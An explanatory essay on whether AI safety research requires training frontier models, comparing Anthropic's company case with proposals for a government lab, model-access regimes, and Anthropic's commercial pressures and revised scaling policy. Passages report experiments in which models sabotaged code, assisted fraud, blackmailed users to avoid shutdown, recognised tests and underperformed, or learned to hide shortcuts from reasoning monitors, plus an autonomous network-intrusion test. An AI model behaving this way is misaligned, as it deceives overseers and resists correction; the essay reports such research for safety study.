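# State and Corporate Incentives in the Argument That AI Safety Requires Frontier Models

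## What is the argument that safety research needs frontier models, and how do companies and governments each make it?

Some of the companies that build artificial intelligence describe it as one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and give that danger as a reason for building it. They argue that safety research requires studying the most capable AI models, so an organisation that cares about safety has to train such models itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Other writers argue that if safety research needs the best models, a state should train them, because it has more money than any firm and no product to sell.

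A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier argument is that good safety research needs frontier models, so an organisation that puts safety first should train them. That organisation is a safety-focused firm in the company version of the argument and a government safety lab in the state version. A government safety lab is a publicly funded and publicly run body that trains frontier models itself and whose stated purpose is AI safety research. The two versions share much of their technical reasoning. The rest of the argument concerns how an organisation behaves once it has a very expensive and very powerful model, and firms and states face different pressures in that position.

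### Models, training and safety research

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, using an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word well. They then fine-tune it, which is a shorter round of training that gets it to answer questions and follow instructions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the procedure adjusts the weights towards the sort of answer they preferred.

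Much of the improvement in AI models comes from scale. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists three ingredients of better models: training data, computation and improved algorithms. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out "scaling laws", regularities that let a developer predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data. Partly because of those laws, they led the training of GPT-3, a model with more than 173 billion weights, and they attributed most of the improvement over GPT-2 to a roughly 250-fold increase in computation. Computation costs money, so frontier models are expensive to build. The frontier also moves. GPT-4 was at the frontier in the spring of 2023 and is now years behind it.

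Anthropic divides safety research into finding better techniques for making AI systems safe and finding better ways to tell how safe a given system is. It puts human feedback training in the first category, though critics have long complained that this training mostly makes the product better. The second category includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly, and mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the network into steps that a person can follow. Researchers can do some of this work on a model that someone else trained if they have model access, meaning permission to test or inspect it, which can range from ordinary queries to its weights and training records.

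### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's statement, published on 8 March 2023, starts from the view that researchers make rapid progress only in close contact with the thing they study. Theory alone has a poor record in AI. For a long time, researchers assumed on theoretical grounds that networks might fail to learn because training would get stuck in "local minima", settings that no small adjustment improves even though far better ones exist. Hardly anyone foresaw adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make serious mistakes. Safety researchers who only theorise could likewise spend years on problems that never arise and overlook real ones.

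That argument supports experiments, but doesn't by itself justify experiments on the largest models. Anthropic conceded that small models could conceivably be good enough. It did not think they were, because large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden changes that nobody predicted. It then gave four more specific reasons.

Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. For example, a model that doesn't recognize it is being tested can't deliberately deceive the tester, so researchers studying whether models do this and how to stop them may have nothing to observe until models are capable enough to try.

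Some safety methods also work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the result more easily. Both require a model that can reason fairly well about text. If a researcher tries these methods on a weak model, they fail, and the researcher does not learn whether they would work on a strong one.

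Another reason is that the worry is about future models, so researchers need to know how a safety method holds up as models grow. They can only measure that trend if they have data from large models. The last reason is that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could supply it. This evidence matters most in what the company called pessimistic scenarios, where safety is essentially unsolvable and the only useful thing a safety lab can still do is warn people.

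These reasons differ in which models they require. A method that needs a capable model needs one above some fixed level of ability, and models at that level become common and cheap as the frontier moves on. Watching for new dangers or extending a trend line requires the newest models every year, so an organisation that accepts those reasons has committed to staying near the frontier for as long as it moves.

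Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it thought it had to develop models itself to work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Nominal" access to someone else's model, such as sending queries through a programming interface, does not let a researcher look inside the network or retrain it. The footnote doesn't mention the intermediate option of giving an outside researcher the weights. Anthropic also thought it important to build an organisation with the know-how to put the latest safety findings into real systems quickly.

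Anthropic acknowledged in the statement that if safety research requires large models, safety researchers end up building the technology they fear and may hasten its dangerous deployment. It called this a difficult trade-off, because too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The company described some of the ways it had tried to balance these risks. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then released it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It generally did not publish its research on raw capability. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models past certain thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and it has since changed those commitments.

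### Hammond's Manhattan Project

Two months later, Samuel Hammond proposed that the American government do something similar on a larger scale. His proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), expands on an essay he had written for *Politico* the week before. Hammond modelled it on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He chose the comparison to distinguish his position from that of people who wanted to pause AI research, since the original project set out to master atomic weapons rather than slow their development.

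Hammond's central idea is that the state should train models far more powerful than private firms currently find economical, including some that there is reason to think are dangerous. Firms train models that they expect to earn back their cost, which leaves many kinds of models unbuilt, including some that matter for safety. For instance, no company was eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that performs worse but is easier to understand. A firm also discovers what the next generation of models can do at about the time it starts selling them, whereas a government that pays for an uneconomical training run might find out years earlier.

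Hammond used interpretability as an example of how far understanding lagged behind. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly a third of one per cent, received an explanation that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what they did. The approach also relied on a stronger model to explain a weaker one, and Hammond pointed out that nobody is going to delay releasing GPT-6 until GPT-8 is available to explain it.

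Other experiments would be too risky for a private firm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested deliberately training AI systems to be bad in order to study how they go wrong, and Hammond wanted the state to do that. Anthropic also planned to train dangerous tendencies into models on purpose, but only into small ones. It wrote that it did not plan to do such research on models capable of serious harm, which is the research Hammond would have the state do.

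The state would run them in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Hammond sorted AI work into three tiers, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle pathogens. Most commercial work would continue unchanged. Companies building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their weights private. The largest training runs could happen only at the secure government sites. Companies would do their own riskiest work there under official supervision, and would also help to plan and test the most powerful models. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the project, and academics would be able to study the insides of large models. The project would be partly a government lab and partly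 a compulsory partnership with industry. It counts as a state version of the frontier argument because the state would own the machines and pay for frontier training in order to learn about safety.

In 2023, Hammond compared the upper estimate for the cost of training GPT-4, $200 million, with the cost of the Manhattan Project, $24 billion in 2023 dollars. The Manhattan Project's budget would have covered 120 such training runs, and Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to push the scaling laws to their limit. Anthropic had made a similar observation in March of that year, noting that training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and took this as a sign that there was plenty of room for growth. Only a year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the *IV. The Project* section of Situational Awareness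 that Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and electricity.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Anthropic nor Hammond set the reasoning out step by step, but both cases fit the same frame:

1. Good safety research needs frontier models.
2. Access to models that other people trained is not enough.
3. The organisation that trains the models will keep putting safety first under pressure.
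4. The safety gained outweighs the harm done by accelerating AI.

If all four hold, the organisation should train frontier models. The organisation is Anthropic in the company version of this argument and a government safety lab in the state version.

Anthropic and Hammond both argue that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic wanted to work at or near the frontier that the market had reached, while Hammond wanted to get ahead of it.

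That difference changes the case against relying on access. Anthropic objected that a query interface does not let researchers examine the network's internals. A government could in principle order a company to provide more than that, and Hammond's project would compel companies to cooperate. He argued for training new models because the ones he most wanted to study did not exist, since no firm would pay for them, and so access could not provide them. Whether safety research needs such models, or whether a state could learn enough by demanding access to commercial ones, is a separate dispute.

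On acceleration, both versions make the large assumption that powerful AI will arrive whatever the company or government does. Hammond wrote that, short of an implausible worldwide crackdown, "AGI is coming whether we like it or not". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how it wants its models to behave, makes the company's "calculated bet" conditional on the same belief. If powerful AI is coming anyway, one more careful developer speeds it up only a little and may make it a good deal safer.

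But companies and government labs would accelerate AI development in different ways. A company sells its models, and each good one pushes competitors to improve theirs. A government lab could keep its models on air-gapped computers, which would remove that commercial pressure, but its purpose would still be to build more advanced models than anyone else has. Hammond admitted that the project might immediately produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, but he preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch an unfriendly system as it misbehaved.

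The versions differ most on the third premise, the incentive premise. Anthropic has to pay for its models by selling them. Askell and colleagues say openly that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. This dependence on sales also affects its safety work. In *The Checklist* (2024), the head of a technical safety research group at Anthropic argued, in a personal capacity, that the company should not settle for safety techniques so cumbersome that only its own staff could use a model under expert watch. On this view, it would need to release its systems widely and fairly soon, partly so that others could benefit and partly to stay viable as a business. The premise therefore has to hold in an organisation that would lose its ability to do the research if it stopped earning, though this does not mean that the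 company will put revenue before safety.

A government safety lab does not need to sell anything, so it can train a model that no customer wants and never release it. But its money comes from a legislature, and its leaders answer to politicians, who answer to voters. Supporters of the state version of the argument call this accountability and count it as a strength, because the lab's leaders must explain their decisions to people who can reward, punish or remove them. The same dependence also exposes the lab to politicians' changing priorities, which in a given year could be safety, beating a foreign rival or cutting the budget.

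Both 2023 texts offer little support for this premise. Anthropic wrote that frontier safety research needs an institution that "can both work with large models and prioritize safety", and offered its governance, hiring and planned commitments as ways to remain one. Hammond said even less about what would keep the government's project to its purpose. He wanted the project to stand outside the usual regulatory process because he feared that established industries would capture AI regulation and thought America's political economy was badly suited to dealing with extreme risks. This may protect the project from lobbyists, but it may also make it less accountable to some of the people a public body normally answers to.

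The comparison between companies and governments depends mostly on the incentive premise. The claims about what research requires are mostly about machines and experiments, which don't depend on who runs them. If interpretability requires a model's weights, it requires them for a company and a government alike. But whether an organisation will keep its priorities for ten or twenty years depends on who pays it and who can dismiss its leaders, and both change when a state takes the company's place.

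The other reason is that the final weighing of safety against acceleration depends on the same premise. Suppose the research would do an amount of good G if the organisation stayed faithful to its purpose, and that accelerating AI does an amount of harm A. Let p be the probability that the organisation does stay faithful. Then, very roughly, training the models is worthwhile only if

p × G > A.

The harm from accelerating AI development occurs whether or not the organisation keeps prioritising safety, but most of the benefit depends on its doing so. If the benefit were three times the harm, the argument would fail for any organisation with less than a one-in-three chance of keeping that priority. This calculation favours the organisation, because it assumes that one that lost interest in safety would do no further harm, even though it would still own a frontier model. Nobody can measure these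 quantities precisely, but the calculation shows why the argument could hold for one organisation and fail for another with equally good scientists and models.

### Who holds each version now

Anthropic still makes the company version of the argument. *The Checklist* called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period before human-level AI, subject to safety constraints that might prove very demanding. By 2026 the company openly described the conditions it works under as far from ideal. Askell and colleagues concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one lab alone would achieve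 much less, since it would mainly change who was in front.

The state version has more advocates than it had in 2023, though few of them make it in Hammond's form. Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would and should end up running the effort to build superintelligence. His reasons included managing the safety problems, defending the work against Chinese espionage, and keeping private executives away from what he compared to the nuclear button. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) started from the incentive premise and argued that companies had already failed to meet it. They wrote that the founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic feared careless development by companies like Google and Meta and claimed that their own labs could be trusted, but that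 market incentives then co-opted both labs. In October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs.

Some calls for public ownership of AI companies are about who gets the money rather than public research on AI safety. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public…* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take a 50 per cent stake in AI companies and to pay the proceeds into a wealth fund, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him he supported the general idea but not the figure. Under such a plan, a government could own half of a company without changing what the company researches.

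Altman has also said something closer to the state version. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, hours after Anthropic had refused a similar deal because it lacked explicit bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Answering questions on X that weekend, Altman wrote that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He was defending an unpopular government contract, and his remark was about who should build AGI, with no mention of what safety research requires.

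Altman's reasoning bears on the incentive premise because he and Anthropic disagree about which kind of organisation is more likely to go wrong when it holds a powerful model. Altman was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and the voters. He also said he would be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) contrasted his deference to elected government with Anthropic's apparent belief that it has a moral duty to check the government where the two conflict.

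Under OpenAI's official position, companies would go on building the models, rather than handing the work to a government project. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. The American government has a similar arrangement. Its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. These agreements give it access to frontier models without having to train any.

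## Does a government need to train models when it can demand access to them?

Part of Anthropic's case for training its own models is that a company can learn very little about anyone else's. It can buy queries to a competitor's model like any other customer, but no competitor will hand over its weights. Nonprofits don't have much more access. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, examines models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but only with their permission. It also receives computing credits from the labs it works with. According to Tech Policy Press, groups without such a relationship often can't get full access to models and training data.

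A state can require access by law, make it a condition of its contracts for AI services, or negotiate for it with much more leverage than METR has. Access may therefore be enough for the American government even if it is not enough for Anthropic. Anyone who wants a government safety lab to train frontier models has to name something the state would learn by training them that it could not learn by inspecting the models companies have already built.

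### How deep access can go

The shallowest form of model access is querying, in which a tester sends the model text and reads its response. The developer's safeguards block dangerous requests from ordinary customers, but the developer can switch them off for a tester it trusts.

A researcher with access to the weights can also look inside the network and fine-tune the model to see how its behaviour changes. The weights could stay on the developer's computers during this work. In an essay on proposals for an international AI laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, the British think tank Chatham House reported a worry that copying models for outside testing would damage the companies' commercial interests and spread the models before anyone had tested them adequately.

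Training records include the data, the settings, the scores the training procedure gave the model's answers, and copies of the network saved at different stages of training. A researcher who has them can try to work out why a model behaves as it does, which is hard to do from the finished weights alone.

A government can also place its own staff inside the developer. They could see models that the company uses internally and has not released, and they would hear about odd results early enough to ask for the relevant records. Hearing about these results matters because even someone with a legal right to every training log has to know which ones to open.

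### What access gives for each of Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason for frontier work was that the worst dangers may appear only in the most capable models. The best recent evidence on this comes from the British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, analysed the likely threats to it, put the design through a security review, and left no deliberate way in. It then had OpenAI models attack the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute reported that GPT-6 Astra also broke in.

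This is good evidence that safety research needs frontier models. A laboratory whose best model was too weak to break in would have seen every attempt fail, and might have concluded that a well-built network was safe from AI. But this is also good evidence that a state doesn't have to train frontier models, since the institute trained none of the models it tested. It needed OpenAI's cooperation because it ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which no ordinary customer can do.

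The result is limited because the simulation had no security team fighting back and a setup error gave the models a head start. A public laboratory running the same test on a model it had trained would have faced the same limits, so they aren't a reason for a government to train its own models.

Queries can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody asked for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in experimental scenarios. One of its authors works at the UK institute. Earlier research in the same line tested models from across the industry, including in scenarios where a model would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic took part in that work too, so even a company can study some dangers in rivals' models without training them.

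Queries reveal least about a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves well as a result. Developers already check for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A researcher with the weights can look inside the network for signs that the model recognises tests, or fine-tune it to see whether it has been deliberately underperforming, even if someone else trained the model.

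The case for access is even stronger when applied to Anthropic's point that some safety methods only work on capable models, because models strong enough for these methods soon become cheap. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) reported that in April 2026 alone, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released models whose weights anyone can download. A state may therefore not need to ask a company for anything to do this kind of work.

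Even Anthropic planned to do some of its research without frontier models, since it meant to train dangerous tendencies only into small models. But a fix that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

Anthropic's argument about trends is that researchers need large models to find out whether a safety method still works as models grow. A state with access to several companies' models could collect more points on that trend line than any one company has. But commercial models differ from each other in many ways at once. If a safety method works on one model and fails on its successor, the cause might be size, new data, or a different round of fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of size requires a family of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Developers train such families to fit their scaling laws, so a state might get this measurement from training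 records if the company measured the right thing, or from the models themselves if the company kept them.

Some facts about a model can be learned only from how it was trained. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers can read to catch misbehaviour. If a developer meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning instead, the model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

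An outsider who could only query that model would find few shortcuts in its reasoning, even after reading a lot of it, and could easily mistake this for an improvement. A careful tester might catch the unmentioned shortcuts by checking the model's work against its explanations, but the evidence of what caused them would be in the training records.

The records would be enough to reveal a mistake like this to anyone who knew to look, so a safety organisation would not have to train models itself to find it. Knowing to look is harder, and this is the best argument for putting government staff inside the developer, where they would hear that a run had gone wrong. They could then deliberately apply the same penalty to a small open model and observe the effect.

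Anthropic's remaining reason was that somebody may have to produce compelling evidence that large models are dangerous. Access may provide better evidence than training. If a state finds a danger in its own experimental model, companies can reply that their products are different, whereas the UK institute tested models that OpenAI had built to sell. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

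However, evidence obtained by permission can come with conditions. Anthropic (2025) invited METR to review its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4, and published METR's review alongside the report. Anthropic also redacted some of the public text. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have more say over what the public can read.

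### How much of this access is voluntary

As of December 2026, nearly all government access to models is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and no British law requires a developer to give it access to a model.

US President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a "voluntary framework". The government asks developers to hand over "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days according to R&D World. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered, so a model that was poor at hacking might not qualify even if it was excellent at deceiving its testers.

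According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already work with the agencies concerned and don't take money from the developers they would assess. This would improve the state's access to models without requiring it to train any.

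The American testing centre's agreements with developers are voluntary too. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a safety accord with the president. They have until 31 December to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors, but face no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had complained to the Senate that voluntary transparency lets companies choose what to disclose, and it wanted mandatory, independent audits.

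Calling companies' compliance "voluntary" may understate the pressure on them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But companies that comply because they fear the current president have no duty to keep complying under the next one.

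The furthest-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined in November. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the aim was for safety never to depend on "a company's promise". Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow.

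The US government already supervises other industries this way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which also proposes examiners inside AI companies, cites federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who oversee work inside weapons factories. Bank examiners can judge whether a bank is sound without running one themselves.

Hashim and colleagues considered delay the biggest problem with the draft SAFE AI Act. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most measures would not take effect for 18 months. According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a lab would release about eleven more models before the evaluators arrived.

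The president may be able to get some information from AI companies without waiting for Congress. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, argued that the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, already permits a quarterly survey of these companies. The survey could cover the abilities of models that they use only internally. But it would give the government only the companies' answers, which is far less than having the weights.

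### The case for training anyway

A state that relies on access to companies' models can lose it. A company can narrow a voluntary agreement when a test embarrasses it, and a legislature can repeal a legal duty to provide access. Chatham House argued that a public laboratory without the most capable models would depend on companies to share information they want to keep to themselves. Even when companies publish their work, the laboratory would learn of it late, and good researchers may not want to work somewhere that is always behind.

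This is a fair description of voluntary access, but it is a reason to require disclosure by law before funding a government laboratory. A legislature might repeal the requirement, but it might also cut the laboratory's budget, and disclosure costs much less to maintain.

Governments outside the United States and China have a stronger case for training their own models, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The US government can send an inspector to OpenAI, while the British government can threaten to restrict OpenAI's sales in Britain. OpenAI may prefer to lose some customers rather than give up its training records. However, governments in Britain's position also have less money to train models.

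A government also needs skilled people to make use of its access. Most of the people who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Inspectors who have never trained a large model may not recognise a strange training log. However, a state lab could keep its staff in practice by training models well short of the frontier, and evaluators inside a company would learn from watching frontier models being trained.

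Hammond objected in 2023 that nobody can inspect a model that doesn't exist, and the power to demand access doesn't solve this problem. Companies choose what to train with customers in mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein observed that OpenAI and others keep finding ways to move resources towards their most profitable uses. Public money does little to make up for this. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited an estimate that private firms invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a programme that lends computing power to American researchers.

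### Which experiments are left

Hammond's most dramatic proposal was to train AI systems to be bad and study how they go wrong. A state no longer needs to train a frontier model from scratch to do much of this. Government researchers with a company's weights and a sealed data centre could fine-tune the model to deceive people, then test whether their methods detect the deception. They would need to train a new model only to study how such tendencies arise over the whole course of training.

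His hope of seeing the next generation of models before the market does has also lost some of its appeal. Companies now use unreleased models internally, so the state could get an early look for the cost of paying evaluators to work inside those companies. To see further ahead, it would have to outspend the companies and build the world's most dangerous model itself in order to study the danger.

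Two kinds of experiment give a government a stronger reason to train its own models. The first is training a large model that gives up some performance to be easier to understand. Hammond's complaint that no company would pay for such a model still seems right, and even the deepest access to commercial models can't replace it.

The other is a controlled comparison of training methods at full scale. OpenAI credits the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to improvements that ranged from the mix of data in its initial training to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. To find out which of these changes improved alignment, a researcher would have to train the model again without one of them. A company has little reason to spend heavily on a worse version of a product it already has, and no one can tell from the original model's weights or records how that version would have turned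 out.

Even for these experiments, a government could pay a company to do the training and keep the right to examine everything the training produced. The government would need its own facility if companies refused the work, if the model was too dangerous to keep on commercial premises, or if it did not trust a company to report results that reflected badly on the company's methods. In any of these cases, it would need only an occasional large training run for a particular experiment, and would not need to stay at the frontier every year.

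This changes the rough calculation for the state version, in which training is worthwhile only if p × G > A. For a state with deep access, G should count only the safety that training adds to what access already provides. In the earlier example, the full benefit was three times the harm, so an organisation needed a better than one-in-three chance of staying faithful to its purpose. If access already gives the state half of that benefit, its lab needs a better than two-in-three chance. If access gives it two thirds, training isn't worthwhile even for a lab that is certain to stay faithful, unless the state can also reduce the harm. The best way to do that is probably to train only occasionally, on sealed computers, without making a product.

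## What do profit and investors do to a company that trains frontier models for safety?

OpenAI first tried to fund frontier research with donations. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own account donors gave about $130 million. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, a rate that would use up all of OpenAI's donations in less than three days.

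Hardly any donors have enough money to train frontier models, so an organisation that accepts the frontier argument has to get it from customers and investors. Most of them are paying for something other than safety research, though they may be happy for the company to do it.

### Why stopping looks self-defeating

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up 1,300 per cent on a year earlier. About 80 per cent of it came from businesses that pay according to how much they use the models. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic can lose a customer soon after a rival releases something better.

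There are signs that this happens. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow for the company. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude models while a new OpenAI model impressed them. He also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer, so model quality may not fully explain it.

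The other source of money is investors. By late October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It filed a prospectus for a public share offering on 26 October. The offering price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on 19 November, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering, and the company does not receive the money from those sales.

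Anthropic has promised much larger sums to its suppliers. An amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, some of which run until 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion in a year, slightly less than it owes for those 12 months. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

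These contracts limit how much money Anthropic would save by pausing training. A research institute that stopped training for six months would expect to save six months of computing costs. Anthropic would still owe much of the money, because some of its agreements require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. It could rent fewer computers in future, but it has to order them years ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too few and could be left unable to pay if it ordered too many.

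Anthropic could survive a short pause. The $131 billion it had before the offering is almost twice its obligations for the coming year, and Amodei says the company plans for growth near the pessimistic end of its forecasts. The greater danger is that customers leave during the pause and don't come back, while the company's obligations keep growing on the assumption that they will return.

If the frontier argument is right, falling behind would also damage the safety work. Anthropic would no longer have its own frontier models to study and would lose some of its influence over other companies. Its safety researchers and its sales staff can therefore oppose a pause for different reasons. This makes the incentive premise very hard to check from outside, because a company would keep training whether it sincerely believed the argument or had started putting revenue first.

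### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models were about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

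The commitment always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The company could also rewrite the policy. Even so, the policy was influential. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

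Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but turned several of the tougher ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. The policy states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

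Under the new version, the company still delays development in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that case it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. The other is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, in which case Anthropic will wait until it matches them. Neither situation covers a close race against developers with weak safeguards, when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic wrote that such a race had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

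Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The safety policy now contains the same reasoning that makes a pause look bad for business.

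Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had passed the next threshold, it would have needed security that he thought it could reach only by pausing, perhaps for years. The people who assessed the models knew this, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. But he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

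Karnofsky's account is valuable because he worked on the policy and supports the company. It suggests that a promise to pause can make safety research worse, since it makes one of the possible findings very costly to the company. It also suggests that this commercial cost can put pressure on the people whose job is to measure danger, even when many of them care about safety. Removing the promise relieves some of that pressure, but a company will always have a commercial reason not to declare its own product dangerous.

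Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would work as a warning. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models gave little help to people making biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and he thought a company that stopped during it would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

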